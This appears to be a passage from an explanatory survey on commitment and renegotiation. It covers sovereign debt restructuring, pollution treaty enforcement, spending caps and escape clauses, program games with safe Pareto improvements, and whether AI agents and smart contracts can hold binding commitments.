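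Creditors have seldom interfered with debtors' trade, which Kletzer and Wright treat as evidence against Bulow and Rogoff's explanation. But if both sides expect sanctions to hurt, they should settle before anyone uses them. Sanctions can therefore be rare even when the threat works, which makes the threat hard to measure.

A default can also damage a country's economy without any action by foreign creditors. *Structuring and Restructuring Sovereign Debt* (2016) notes that Argentina's output fell by more than 15% in 2001–02, and attributes a steep loss to the disruption of the country's banks. A government can't undo this damage afterward by offering creditors a better deal.

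### How hard it should be to restructure a bond

The models above mostly treat the creditors as a single party, but thousands of people may own a government's bonds. Suppose a country owes ten creditors 100 each and can pay only 600 in total. All ten would be better off accepting 60 each than fighting for years. But if nine accept, the tenth may be able to demand the full 100, because little of the debt is still in dispute and the country wants to end the default. Each creditor therefore wants to refuse while the others accept.

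For a long time, most government bonds under New York law allowed each holder to refuse a cut in payments. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, holders of about 93% of the debt accepted new bonds worth much less, in two rounds that ended in 2010. Some of those who refused sued, and a New York judge ordered Argentina not to pay the new bonds unless it also paid these holdouts in full. The order took effect in 2014 and pushed the country into another default. In 2016 Argentina agreed to pay four of the largest holdouts about $4.65 billion, roughly three-quarters of their claims.

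A collective action clause lets a majority of bondholders accept new terms that also bind those who refuse. Early versions required a separate vote on each bond, so an investor could still buy enough of a small one to block a deal. In 2014 the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published a model clause that allows a single vote across many bonds. Holders of 75% of the combined debt can bind the rest if everyone gets the same offer. Governments soon adopted this clause in most new international bonds.

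Bonds can run for decades, so investors in 2026 still hold some with the older terms. Hamilton Reserve Bank bought more than a quarter of one such bond from Sri Lanka, enough to block a vote to change its terms, and sued for full payment in 2022. The clauses also don't bind other governments or state banks that have lent to the same country. Zambia defaulted in 2020 and didn't complete its bond exchange until 2024, partly because it also had to reach agreement with these lenders. Governments still have no bankruptcy court that could bind all their creditors.

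Some economists think restructuring should be difficult. *Structuring and Restructuring Sovereign Debt* describes an argument by Dooley and Shleifer that borrowers and lenders deliberately made the debt hard to restructure. As with the expensive lawyers in the deposit example, the difficulty of renegotiating helps deter default. If a country could cut its debts easily, lenders would have to lower its credit ceiling.

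But the same obstacles hurt countries that default because of bad luck. Eichengreen and Mody compared bonds that allowed majority votes with bonds that didn't, and found that the votes lowered borrowing costs for more creditworthy governments and raised them for less creditworthy ones. Lenders seem to have worried about easy restructuring mainly when they already doubted that the borrower would pay. A 75% threshold partly reduces this worry, because the country has to persuade most of its creditors that they couldn't do better by refusing.

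### Why polluters might forgive a free rider

A pollution treaty binds many countries, and each benefits when the others pollute less. The obvious way to punish a country that breaks the treaty is for the others to pollute as well. But this harms them too, and *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (2004) points out that they would therefore all gain by skipping the punishment.

*A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Barrett 1999) uses this problem to calculate how many countries can cooperate. In a simple version of the model, a country that cuts its pollution loses 9 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. Each country would therefore rather pollute, whatever the others do, because cutting leaves it 7 worse off. But if ten countries all cut, each gains 20 − 9 = 11.

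If renegotiation were impossible, the ten countries could threaten to pollute forever after anyone broke the treaty. A sufficiently patient country would never give up 11 a year to save 7 once. With renegotiation, they need something like the penance in the prisoner's dilemma. The offender cuts its pollution for a year while the others pollute, and then everyone goes back to cutting. Each punisher's payoff that year is 2, all from the offender's cut. The punishers will want to go through with this only if cooperating instead would give each of them no more than 2.

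| Countries in the treaty | Each gains if all cut | Each punisher gains while only the offender cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 2 |

Five countries will carry out the punishment, which deters cheating if the discount factor δ is at least 7/8. Six countries would rather forgive the offender, so the threat fails.

In general, suppose cutting costs c and gives each of N countries a benefit of b. Cooperation is then worth Nb − c to each country, while punishing is worth b. The punishment survives renegotiation if b is at least Nb − c, or equivalently if

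N ≤ c/b + 1

With the numbers above, the limit is 5.5 countries. Barrett remarks that three countries may be too many for some problems, while for others even 200 is a small number. Under the formula, if a cut costs a country 1.5 times the benefit it brings to each country, the limit is 2.5, so three countries can't cooperate. If the ratio is 199.5, the limit is 200.5, so 200 countries can.

Large treaties pass this test only when the total benefit barely covers the cost, so they achieve little. Each country's net gain from cooperating is at most b, however many countries take part. With 200 countries and a cost of 199.5b, for example, each country pays 199.5b and receives 200b, a net gain of 0.5b.

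If ten countries face the problem in the table, five of them can sign a treaty while the rest pollute. The five members then gain 1 each and the outsiders 10 each. No member has a reason to leave, because the remaining four would lose by continuing to cut and would stop. But no outsider wants to join, because its gain would fall from 10 to 3. In a 1994 paper, Barrett had also tested whether countries would want to join or leave a treaty. He found there too that many countries would sign only when full cooperation offered little more than each country acting alone.

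### Using fewer punishers

Barrett's limit arises because everyone punishes at once. A country that joins in the punishment saves 9 but loses 2 from the extra pollution for every punisher, including itself. With four punishers, each loses 8 and comes out 1 ahead, but with five, each loses 10 and comes out behind. There can therefore be at most c/b punishers, though the treaty can have more members than that.

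Asheim and three co-authors used this idea in 2006 to argue for regional treaties. Suppose the ten countries form two regions of five. If one country breaks its treaty, the other four in its region pollute for a year while the offender and the other region keep cutting. Each punisher gets 12, compared with 11 under full cooperation, so it wants to carry out the punishment. The offender gets 3, and this loss of 8 deters it as before, so all ten countries can cooperate. Froyn and Hovi noted in 2008 that a single global treaty could do the same if it allowed only some of its members to punish.

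This satisfies weak renegotiation-proofness (WRP), which with many players requires only that no continuation be better for every one of them. The four punishers prefer the punishment because they gain 1 each from it. But the five countries in the other region have done nothing wrong, and their payoffs fall from 11 to 3 each. Any one of them could pay each punisher a little more than 1 to relent and still be better off. If governments can make such payments, the punishers can't be expected to go through with the punishment.

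WRP leaves this out because it assumes the group can act only by unanimous consent and without payments between members. That may be realistic when countries are slow to agree on payments, since a punishment that lasts a year may be over before they reach a deal. Kletzer and Wright's lending model passes a stricter test, which requires that no smaller group can gain by making its own agreement.

Asheim and his co-authors, like Barrett, assume that every country can see exactly what the others have emitted. A mistake would cause large losses in either model. If the five-country treaty punished an innocent member, four countries would pollute for a year, and the five countries' combined gain would fall from 5 to 1. The regional version limits how many countries react, but their pollution would still spread beyond the region. It also needs every country to belong to some region. With twelve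 countries and two treaties of five, the remaining two would free-ride.

### Moving the burden instead of polluting more

In 2011, Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou proposed a punishment that doesn't increase total pollution. If a country falls short of its target, the treaty raises that country's next target and lowers everyone else's by the same amount in total.

Suppose ten countries each have to cut 10 units, and every unit has the costs and benefits given above. One country cuts only 7, so its shortfall is 3 and the average shortfall is 0.3. The rule changes each country's next target by a multiple of the difference between its own shortfall and the average. If the multiple is 2, the offender's next target rises by 5.4, to 15.4, and every other target falls by 0.6, to 9.4, which keeps the total at 100.

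The offender saves 21 in the first year, because each unit it doesn't cut saves it 9 and costs it 2 in lost benefits. The next year, it pays 48.6 to cut an extra 5.4 units and gets nothing in return, because the total cut hasn't changed. This penalty deters the shortfall if δ is at least 0.43. The other countries save 5.4 each that year and have no reason to forgive the offender, since they would then have to cut more themselves or put up with more pollution.

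The rule works for the same reason as paying a deposit to the customer instead of burning it. It works for any number of countries, and Heitzig and his co-authors show that, under fairly general conditions, even a group of countries can't gain by falling short together. Errors in measuring emissions also do less harm, because they shift some of the burden to the wrong country but don't change total pollution.

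However, a country must be able to meet its enlarged target. If the offender in the example emits only 12 units in total, it can't cut 15.4, and the treaty has to spread the penalty over several years. The rule also gives countries a strong reason to hide their emissions. A country that can conceal its shortfall saves 21 and avoids the later penalty, so the treaty needs inspectors or satellites that the members trust.

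The hardest assumption is that countries will accept targets and stay in the treaty, because the rule redistributes duties only among those that do. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a somewhat similar penalty. A country that missed its target for 2008–2012 was supposed to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the next period. Canada's emissions were far above its target, but it announced in December 2011 that it was leaving the treaty, as the rules allowed, and the penalty never applied to it.

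## How much flexibility a good commitment should keep

The Kyoto Protocol was too easy to leave, but a commitment can also be too strict, like a contract deadline with no exception for floods. People therefore want some freedom to respond to news, even though that freedom also lets them give in to temptation.

### A spending cap with free choice below it

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study this trade-off using a person who saves for retirement. Before the year begins, she can restrict how she will divide her money between spending, c, and savings, k. During the year she learns her taste shock, θ, which measures how much she values spending now. Nobody else can observe θ, so the restriction can't depend on it. By then the present also tempts her, and she maximises

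θU(c) + βW(k)

Here U and W are the values of spending and saving. Beforehand, she would have wanted to maximise θU(c) + W(k). The number β, which measures her present bias, is 1 if she feels no temptation and lower the more tempted she is.

Suppose her need this year is equally likely to be any number between 50 and 150. If her need is n and she spends c, one more unit of spending is worth n/c, while a unit of savings is always worth 1. She should therefore spend n. But if β is 0.8, she values a unit of savings at only 0.8 and spends 1.25n.

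| Rule | What she spends | Average loss, in units of savings |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 25% more than she needs | 2.7 |
| Fixed amount | 100, whatever her need | 4.3 |
| Cap of 125 | 25% more than she needs, up to 125 | 1.4 |

The fixed amount is the worst of the three because it doesn't vary with her need. The cap lets her choose how much to spend when her need is low and she can do little harm, and limits her spending when she would otherwise overspend most.

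The best cap equals her average need in the years when it binds. Here that cap is 125, which binds when her need is above 100, and her average need in those years is 125. In those years, she spends too much if her need is below 125 and too little if it is higher, and these errors balance. She would like to spend more than 150 whenever her need is above 120, but there is no reason to let her, because she never needs that much.

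If temptation is stronger, the cap should be lower. With β = 0.6, the best cap is 107. With β = 0.5, it is 100, which is what she would want to spend even with the lowest possible need, so she spends 100 every year and has no flexibility left.

How much flexibility she should keep also depends on her uncertainty about her need. Suppose her need can only be 80 or 120. If β is at least 0.81, she can limit herself to those two amounts, because with a need of 80 she would rather spend too little than jump to 120. If β is below two-thirds, she would want to spend more than 120 even with a need of 80, so a single fixed amount is best. If β is between these values, she has to set the larger amount above 120 so that she won't choose it when her need is 80.

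Amador and colleagues prove that when needs vary continuously up to some maximum, the best rule always includes a cap. If needs have no upper limit and extreme ones are common enough, the best rule may have no cap.

A cap with free choice below it is the best rule if and only if F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) increases with θ until the cap binds, where F(θ) is the probability of a taste shock no larger than θ and f is its density. The density therefore must not fall too steeply. With β = 0.8, a taste shock that is 1% larger can be up to about 6% less likely. If the density falls faster, she can gain by also banning a range of amounts below the cap. When she would have chosen an amount in that range, she would move to one end of it, and she would move to the lower end often enough to make the ban worthwhile.

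### Central banks with limited independence

A central bank faces a similar problem when it knows more about the economy than the public does but is tempted to create surprise inflation. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) finds that the best solution is a legal cap on inflation. The bank should have less discretion when the temptation is severe and its private information is unimportant, and none in extreme cases.

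In 1992, Lohmann instead proposed a penalty for overriding the central bank. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and it incurs the penalty if it overrules the banker. Suppose the penalty is 10. In normal times, the banker's policy leaves the government 4 worse off than its own preferred policy would, so the government doesn't interfere. After a severe shock, the banker's preferred policy would leave the government 25 worse off. The banker then adjusts the policy until the government is only 10 worse off and has no reason to overrule it. The banker therefore accommodates the government only when a shock is large.

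This works only if the government can't make an override easier when it wants one. If a simple vote in parliament can do that, the banker has little real independence.

### A price for breaking the rules temporarily

Most trade agreements contain an escape clause, which lets a country suspend some of its obligations without leaving. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) explain these clauses with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each government's temptation to raise trade barriers varies with political pressure at home.

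Suppose raising barriers for a year is worth 5 to a government in an ordinary year and 120 in a bad one, when a threatened industry is lobbying hard. The other country loses 20 either way. One year in twenty is bad, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If the agreement has no escape clause and collapses forever after any violation, a government loses at most 83 in present value by violating it. That deters violations in ordinary years, but the first bad year ends the agreement.

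Now suppose a government can raise barriers for a year if it pays 40, which it will do only in a bad year. It could also raise them without paying, but the agreement would then collapse, and preserving it is worth 110. So in a bad year it pays, and goes back to low barriers the next year.

If the price were below 5, governments would use the clause every year, and the agreement would achieve nothing. If it were above about 88, a government in a bad year would rather leave the agreement. Within these limits, the clause makes the agreement last longer and may make governments more willing to sign it. The trade institution only has to tell the other members whether the country has paid, and no outsider has to collect the price.

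In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the country that uses the escape clause pays a price, but the other country doesn't receive it. If the other country did receive it, a price of 20 would cover its loss, and a government would use the clause only when it gained more than the other country lost. Rosendorff and Milner compare this to the legal theory of efficient breach, which holds that breaking a contract and paying damages can be better than performing it.

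Using an escape clause must carry a penalty, partly because other countries can't tell how much political pressure a government is under. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) studies how to design an agreement when governments have this private information and no outsider enforces the agreement. A low penalty might also encourage industries to lobby, because they know their government can easily help them. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* argues that models miss important effects of escape clauses if they treat political pressure only as an outside shock.

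Countries do seem to avoid escape clauses that carry a penalty. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it harmed or face retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner report that countries invoked this clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping rules, which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onward. But antidumping duties also let a government target particular exporters, so this comparison isn't a clean test of the theory.

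### Who would agree to waive the limit

A cap or an exit price is itself a commitment, and the parties may later want to drop it. In the savings example, the person could enforce her cap by putting money in an account that she can't touch until retirement. But a bank might lend to her against that account. She and the bank would both agree to the loan, and the only loser would be her earlier self, who can no longer object. The cap works only if the law or the account's terms prevent her from borrowing against the account.

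A penalty for leaving an agreement is more likely to survive renegotiation if it is paid to the other country, like a deposit paid to a customer. If the penalty consists of legal costs or a painful reform programme, both countries may be happy to avoid it.

Under GATT, governments often bypassed the escape clause. An importing country would instead persuade an exporter to limit its own sales. The exporter could then charge more for what it still sold, and the importing government avoided the clause's formal requirements. These "voluntary export restraints" suited both governments but raised prices for customers, who had no say. In the Uruguay Round, which created the World Trade Organization, governments banned them. They also made the escape clause easier to use by ruling out retaliation for the first three years after a country invoked it.

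### When the government can break the limit

Governments often adopt limits on their own deficits. Halac and Yared (2022) report in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* that 92 countries had fiscal rules in 2015, up from seven in 1990, but that governments complied only about half the time. Halac and Yared therefore assume that a government can always overspend, and that society can only threaten it with a limited penalty that also hurts society.

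Suppose such a government has needs between 50 and 150 and β = 0.8, as in the savings example. It will always respect a cap of 125 if the maximum penalty is at least 13.5. If the maximum is only 5, it will break that cap whenever its need exceeds about 130. A cap of 147 is then better for society, and the government will respect it even with a need of 150. The average loss is still 1.8 under this higher cap, compared with 2.7 without a rule.

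Halac and Yared find that if the available penalties are weak and severe shocks are rare, it can be better to keep a tight limit and accept that the government will occasionally break it. A limit loose enough for a once-in-a-century emergency would do little to restrain the government in the other ninety-nine years. Some violations may therefore be expected under a good rule, although this doesn't show that the actual violations were justified.

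Under their conditions, the government should face no penalty if it respects the limit and the maximum penalty if it doesn't. Smaller penalties for smaller violations would be wasteful, because society bears part of every penalty. If penalties hurt only the government, society could vary them with the amount of overspending, like a tax, and achieve the ideal outcome.

Because the penalty hurts both sides, both would want to cancel it once the government has overspent, just as the supplier and customer wanted to rescue the deposit. Halac and Yared assume that society can commit to the penalty, but the problem remains if the rule has to enforce itself. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Self-Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2017), the punishment for breaking the limit is a period in which the rules encourage further overspending. A public that could renegotiate would want to skip that period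 and restore discipline at once.

Bond markets may provide a penalty that is harder to waive, because a government and its voters can't agree between themselves to lower the interest rate. European Union countries that broke their fiscal limits had interest spreads 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points higher, on average, than those that complied. But lenders may have been reacting to the countries' poor finances rather than to the violations.

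### Flexibility in the contract or by agreement later

A cap and an escape clause both build flexibility into the original agreement. One party can use that flexibility without asking the others, on terms they all agreed on in advance, whereas renegotiation needs everyone's consent.

The supplier with the deadline illustrates the difference. Finishing on time costs it 70, or 130 after a flood, and is worth 90 to the customer. If the contract lets the supplier be late for a payment of 90, it will pay that after a flood, and the customer will be no worse off. If the contract instead sets an enormous penalty for lateness, the supplier has to negotiate its release, and splitting the gains evenly puts the price at 110.

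The job is late in both cases, but the supplier's incentive to protect the site against floods differs. A flood reduces the pair's total gain by 20, because they lose a job worth 90 that would have cost 70. With the built-in price, a flood also costs the supplier 20, since it pays 90 instead of 70. With renegotiation, a flood costs the supplier 40, so the supplier will spend too much on protection. A weak penalty would have the opposite effect. If the supplier could always settle for 50, it would be late even without a flood.

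Built-in flexibility also avoids bargaining after circumstances change. This matters more when an agreement has many members, any of which could hold out. Rosendorff and Milner expect renegotiating an entire trade agreement to cost far more than using an escape clause. But the parties must agree on the clause before they know whether they will need it.

An escape clause can deal with some unforeseen events, because the supplier can pay the 90 whatever the reason for the delay. But it can't deal with a change that makes the price wrong. Suppose the customer's project slips, so that finishing on time is now worth only 20 to the customer. The supplier would still spend 70 on overtime to avoid paying 90. Renegotiation helps here, because the supplier could pay the customer 45 for permission to be late, and both would be 25 better off.

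So it often makes sense to build in flexibility for common problems and leave the rest to renegotiation. The contract can also set out how it may be changed, as collective action clauses do for government bonds. But if one party has private information, the right to ask for an exception can undo the commitment. The saver, for example, could claim an unusual need every year. Whoever approves exceptions must be able to check such claims, or lose something by accepting a false one.

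A notice period can sometimes replace that check. In Amador and colleagues' model, the saver overvalues spending only in the current year. If she can change next year's cap but not this year's, she has no reason to set it too high. A notice period wouldn't restrain a government that expects to be in office next year and to overvalue its spending then too. It also wouldn't help in an emergency, when waiting a year for permission may be as bad as never getting it.

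## Programs that commit to renegotiate with each other

An escape clause fixes in advance how one party may leave an agreement. Two parties can also fix in advance how they will renegotiate, if each can see exactly what the other has committed to. Researchers study this with program games, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's code and then chooses an action for its owner. The players submit their programs at the same time, and researchers assume that nobody can alter the code afterwards.

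### Cooperating with an identical program

Suppose two players face the earlier prisoner's dilemma only once, so both would ordinarily defect and get 0. In the program game, each can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, they get 2 each. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither gains by switching.

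*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) lists four works that describe this program, from McAfee's in 1984 to Tennenholtz's in 2004. The program needs no court and no second round, so the players have no later punishment to call off.

The comparison is fragile, because two programs that differ by a single comma defect against each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a more robust program. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program and cooperates only if the simulated program does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates outright, and every program up the chain then cooperates too. With ε at 1%, the chain is 100 programs long on average.

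### Why commitments can still clash

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies a game in which the players want different things. In this game, two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot.

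| Outcome | Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Person 1 could submit a program that always chooses slot 1. She gets the slot she prefers if person 2's program chooses slot 1 against exactly that program and slot 2 against any other, but she gets nothing if his program always chooses slot 2. If she thinks the chance of the yielding program is q, insisting on slot 1 is worth 3q to her and giving in is worth 1, so she insists if q is above 1/3. If he reasons the same way about her, they both insist and both get nothing.

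Being able to read each other's code doesn't prevent this, because each person has to commit before seeing the other's program. She could submit a program that backs down whenever it meets a stubborn one, but that would encourage him to submit a stubborn one. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume only that each program is the best one given its owner's beliefs, which may be wrong, rather than that the players reach an equilibrium in the usual sense.

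### A program that renegotiates

Their remedy is to put the original program, which they call the default, inside another one. The resulting renegotiation program works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default against the other program.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. It looks up the replacement that its owner has named for that outcome, which must be at least as good for both players, and checks whether the other program names the same one.
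4. If the two match, it plays its part in the replacement.
5. If they don't match, it does what its default would have done.

Suppose each default chooses its owner's favourite slot, and both owners have named slot 3 as the replacement for any clash. The programs detect that the defaults would clash and that the replacements match, so they choose slot 3, and each person gets 1 instead of 0. If person 2 had named slot 2 as the replacement, or had submitted a program that always chooses slot 2, the two choices would still have clashed.

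This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how people play that never leaves any of them worse off, whatever they would have done otherwise, and sometimes leaves somebody better off. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as a war would. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, for people who send representatives to play a game for them. They asked whether giving the representatives new instructions could guarantee an improvement even if nobody could put probabilities on what the representatives would do.

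*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains why an ordinary compromise may not be enough. In the game of Chicken, two players each choose to dare or swerve.

| | Original payoffs | Improved payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

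If each player expects the other to swerve, each expects 5 and will turn down a coin toss to decide who dares, which would give each an average of 3. The players can accept the improved payoffs without agreeing about what would have happened. Every original payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5, so the choice between daring and swerving is the same as before. In both versions, daring is better if the chance that the other player dares is below 1/6. The players should therefore choose as they would have anyway, and neither can lose by the change.

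To produce these payoffs, the players announce their choices and commit to a different way of acting on them. If both announce that they will dare, they draw lots and actually dare with a chance of only 5/12. The other improvements use an extra action that gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 1 then pays player 2 a share, without which player 2 would never choose that action.

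### What each player can count on

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about beliefs discussed below, a player does at least as well by putting her program inside some renegotiation program. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or names a different replacement, she gets what she would have got without renegotiation. If the replacements match, she gets at least that much. They also assume that an indifferent player chooses to renegotiate.

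But this doesn't settle which replacement to name. If she names slot 1 and he names slot 2, they have the same clash as before. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program accept a whole set of replacements. If the sets overlap, the programs use a shared rule to pick an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. The players don't need to bargain over the rule, because they could get the same result under a different rule by adjusting their sets.

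These programs guarantee each player at least their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Each player's lowest payoff among these is 1, so both are guaranteed at least 1.

After a clash, person 1's program accepts any outcome that gives person 2 a payoff of exactly 1 and person 1 a payoff between 1 and 3, including lotteries between slots 1 and 3. She risks little by accepting these outcomes, because they give him no more than he would get by conceding slot 1 entirely. Person 2's program does the same with the roles swapped. Both programs accept a payoff of 1 each, so they can always agree on that.

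The outcomes her program accepts have to depend on which ones his would accept. Suppose their sets would otherwise lead to an outcome worth 1.5 to her and 0.5 to him. If her program also accepted an outcome worth 1 to each of them, the rule might pick it, and she would lose 0.5. So in this case her program adds only outcomes worth 1 to him and at least 1.5 to her.

The guarantee matters most when a clash would be very destructive. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) gives the example of two countries dividing a territory worth 100. If they fail to agree, they fight a war that costs each country 50. With renegotiation programs, neither country can end up worse off than if it had handed over the whole territory.

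The players can't count on more than this. In the scheduling game, a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each person an average of 2, compared with 1 at slot 3. But if person 1 thinks there is more than an even chance that person 2's program will accept slot 1, she expects to do better by holding out for it than by agreeing to the coin toss, even though she gets slot 3 if his program refuses. If he thinks the same about her program and slot 2, they both hold out and end up at slot 3. Further rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help, even if each round has to make both players better off. DiGiovanni and colleagues construct beliefs under which each player concedes a tiny amount per round, expecting the other to concede almost everything by the end, and both finish barely above the guaranteed minimum.

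### Whether the other side will take advantage

These results assume that nobody punishes a player for being willing to renegotiate. A program that doesn't renegotiate is assumed to treat a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat the default program inside it. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that anyone would treat them differently, since a renegotiation program and its default behave identically towards a program that doesn't renegotiate.

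Using a renegotiation program could lower person 1's payoff by accident, though. In the scheduling game, the yielding program yields to a program that always chooses slot 1. If it recognises that program only by its exact text, it won't yield when the same program is the default inside a renegotiation program, and person 1 will get 0 instead of 3. To avoid this, the yielding program would have to find the default inside the renegotiation program and respond to that.

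A more serious objection is that the proof assumes person 2's program won't become more demanding if person 1's program offers the fallback, which guarantees each person a payoff of 1. Suppose person 2 would otherwise settle for the coin toss, which is worth 2 to him. Without the fallback, holding out for slot 2 gives him 3 if person 1 accepts and 0 if she refuses, so he holds out only if he thinks the chance that she accepts is above two-thirds. With the fallback, he gets 1 even if she refuses, so a chance above one-half is enough, and she may lose by offering the fallback.

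*Update for readers*, a note added to Macé and colleagues' article, credits this objection to Lukas Finnveden and calls the original argument "pretty questionable". The proposed repair is to offer the fallback only to programs that don't become more demanding because of it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) agrees that the published program invites exploitation and thinks the repair is straightforward, but hasn't confirmed it formally. Another worry is that people may set their demands using crude information, such as whether the other side renegotiates at all, and demand more from anyone who does.

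### Whether renegotiation makes the defaults harsher

In repeated games, renegotiation weakens threats because a player tempted to cheat can expect forgiveness afterwards. With a renegotiation program, a player instead commits before anyone acts to a default, a replacement for it, and the conditions for using the replacement. The default still applies against any program that doesn't meet those conditions, so players whose programs do meet them can avoid a destructive outcome with each other while keeping the threat against everyone else.

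But "safe" means only that both players do at least as well as they would have with the same defaults and no renegotiation. Players who expect their programs to renegotiate might choose harsher defaults, just as the supplier who expected to recover part of the deposit chose to be late.

The scheduling game shows how this could happen. Without renegotiation, person 1 insists on slot 1 only if she thinks he will yield with probability above 1/3. If she knows that any clash will lead to slot 3, insisting gives her 3 if he yields and 1 if he doesn't. Yielding would also give her 1, so she insists however unlikely he is to yield. If she would otherwise have yielded and met him at slot 2, they now meet at slot 3, and he gets 1 instead of 3.

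DiGiovanni recognises this as a form of moral hazard, like driving less carefully because one is insured. People would then agree to renegotiate only with someone whose demands don't rise as a result, and DiGiovanni proposes two ways to make this condition precise.

Under "participation independence", a player makes the same demands whether or not the other side agrees to renegotiate. The 2024 model satisfies this automatically, because the players choose their programs independently and each default stays the same whether or not the other program renegotiates. Person 2 has no reason to refuse, because he would face the same demand for slot 1 and get 0 instead of 1. For players who commit one after the other, Macé and colleagues describe unpublished work in which programs renegotiate only with others that meet this condition. This approach requires stronger assumptions about beliefs.

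This protects person 2's decision to take part, but it doesn't stop person 1 from choosing a harsher default. A stricter condition, "foreknowledge independence", requires person 1 to make the same demands she would have made if she had known from the start that person 2 wouldn't renegotiate. She fails this test in the example, because she would have given in if she had known. Her harsher default also does damage if she meets someone whose program doesn't renegotiate, because the clash then happens. DiGiovanni reports that some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, but that the exact argument for it is unclear.

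The order in which people make their commitments may matter, as it does with another kind of safe Pareto improvement, the surrogate goal, which gives threateners something harmless to aim at. For example, a company might build a negotiating program that treats losing a worthless file as slightly worse than losing the company's records. An extortionist would then threaten the file, and carrying out the threat would destroy nothing of value. If the program already has this goal when it decides how firmly to resist demands, it has a reason to be careful, because it is built to protect the file. If the company makes that decision first, it can be reckless, because it knows any threat will target a file it doesn't value.

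## Whether AI agents can make commitments that nobody later rewrites

The program games in the previous section assume that nobody can alter a program after its owner submits it. In practice, a promise made by an AI agent could come undone in four ways:

- the agent could change its own behaviour
- its owner or developer could alter, overrule or replace it
- both parties could agree to cancel the contract
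- both parties could leave the contract in place and sign a second one that undoes it

A change made by the agent or its owner alone is limited commitment, while cancelling a contract and signing a second one are both forms of renegotiation. Code that nobody can edit may prevent unilateral changes and cancellation, but not the signing of a second contract.

### A second contract that undoes the first

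In the adaptation game, a seller can spend 8 to raise a unit's value to the buyer from 10 to 22, and the buyer has an option to buy the unit for 15. The option gives the seller a reason to adapt the unit only if the parties cannot trade after the option expires.

Suppose the parties put the option into a program that neither can edit, stop or delete. The option lapses at midnight. The next morning the parties can still gain by trading, so they write a new contract at a lower price without changing the program. A buyer who expects this lets the option lapse, and the seller doesn't adapt the unit, just as when the option is open to renegotiation. In the experiments with people and language models, the ban on later trade worked because the experimenters ended the game.

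To discourage later trade, the parties could lock up a bond that the program destroys if the buyer ever gets the unit after the option has lapsed. If the buyer can name the price, a bond of more than 15 is enough, because trading later would leave the buyer with less than the 7 it gets by using the option. With an even split, a bond of more than 8 is enough. But the program needs a way to detect the later sale, which the parties might hide by trading through a subsidiary. The bond also has to stay locked up for as long as the unit is useful.

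Fixed code is better suited to the supplier's deposit of 100 than to the seller's unit, because a program can control the money but not the unit. If the program holds the deposit and destroys it after a late job, no second contract can bring it back.

But the program still needs input on whether the job was late. If that input is the customer's report, the supplier can offer the customer 50 to report falsely that the job was on time, and neither of them has to change the code. Being late then costs the supplier only 50, as it did with the release form, so the supplier doesn't work the overtime.

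Smart contracts are programs that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically. They usually run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts* (Gans, 2019) argues that a blockchain can make it cheaper for the parties to check what has happened, but doesn't in itself make it cheaper to prove it to an outsider. Gans considers taking the evidence from shipping companies' records or sensors.

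Better evidence may matter more than unchangeable code. If a sensor could show whether the seller had adapted the unit, the contract could require the buyer to pay 15 for an adapted unit. The seller would have no reason to accept less later, so the parties would have nothing to renegotiate.

### Fines that nobody can waive

Holden and Malani argue in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (2019) that smart contracts can impose damages that the parties can't renegotiate and courts can't block or reverse. They illustrate hold-up with a 1902 American case. A company hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 for the season, plus two cents for each salmon. Once it had taken them to Alaska, they refused to fish for less than $100. The company agreed but later disputed the raise. One court upheld the raise, but a higher court overturned that decision.

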